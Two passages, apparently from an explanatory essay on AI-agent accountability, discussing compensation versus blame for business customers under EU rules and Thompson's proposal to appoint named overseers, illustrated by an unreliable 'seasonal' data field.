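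Whether a customer can get compensation is also a separate question from whether anyone is to blame. The garden centre can probably claim under its supply contract even if nobody acted badly. The campsite, which orders each April without a contract, may have no claim even if several people were careless. For business customers like the campsite, the view that nobody has to answer is close to the truth. A supplier is generally free to stop serving a business customer, the GDPR doesn't protect companies, and the new product rules exclude business losses. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on liability for AI in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025.

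Thompson would have an organization name particular people, before the next mistake, to watch for faults in how it works and to correct them or recommend changes. If they fail, everyone knows whom to hold responsible, even when many people contributed to the harm. In this company, one person could be responsible for the meaning of "seasonal" and for deciding when an agent may rely on it.

Thompson wants such overseers to be both knowledgeable and independent, but concedes that these qualities can conflict. The sales administrator knows better than anyone which "seasonal" entries are unreliable, but reports to the sales director, who wants the list cleared by Friday. An outside auditor could refuse the director more easily, but might not know that everyone's entry started as "no".
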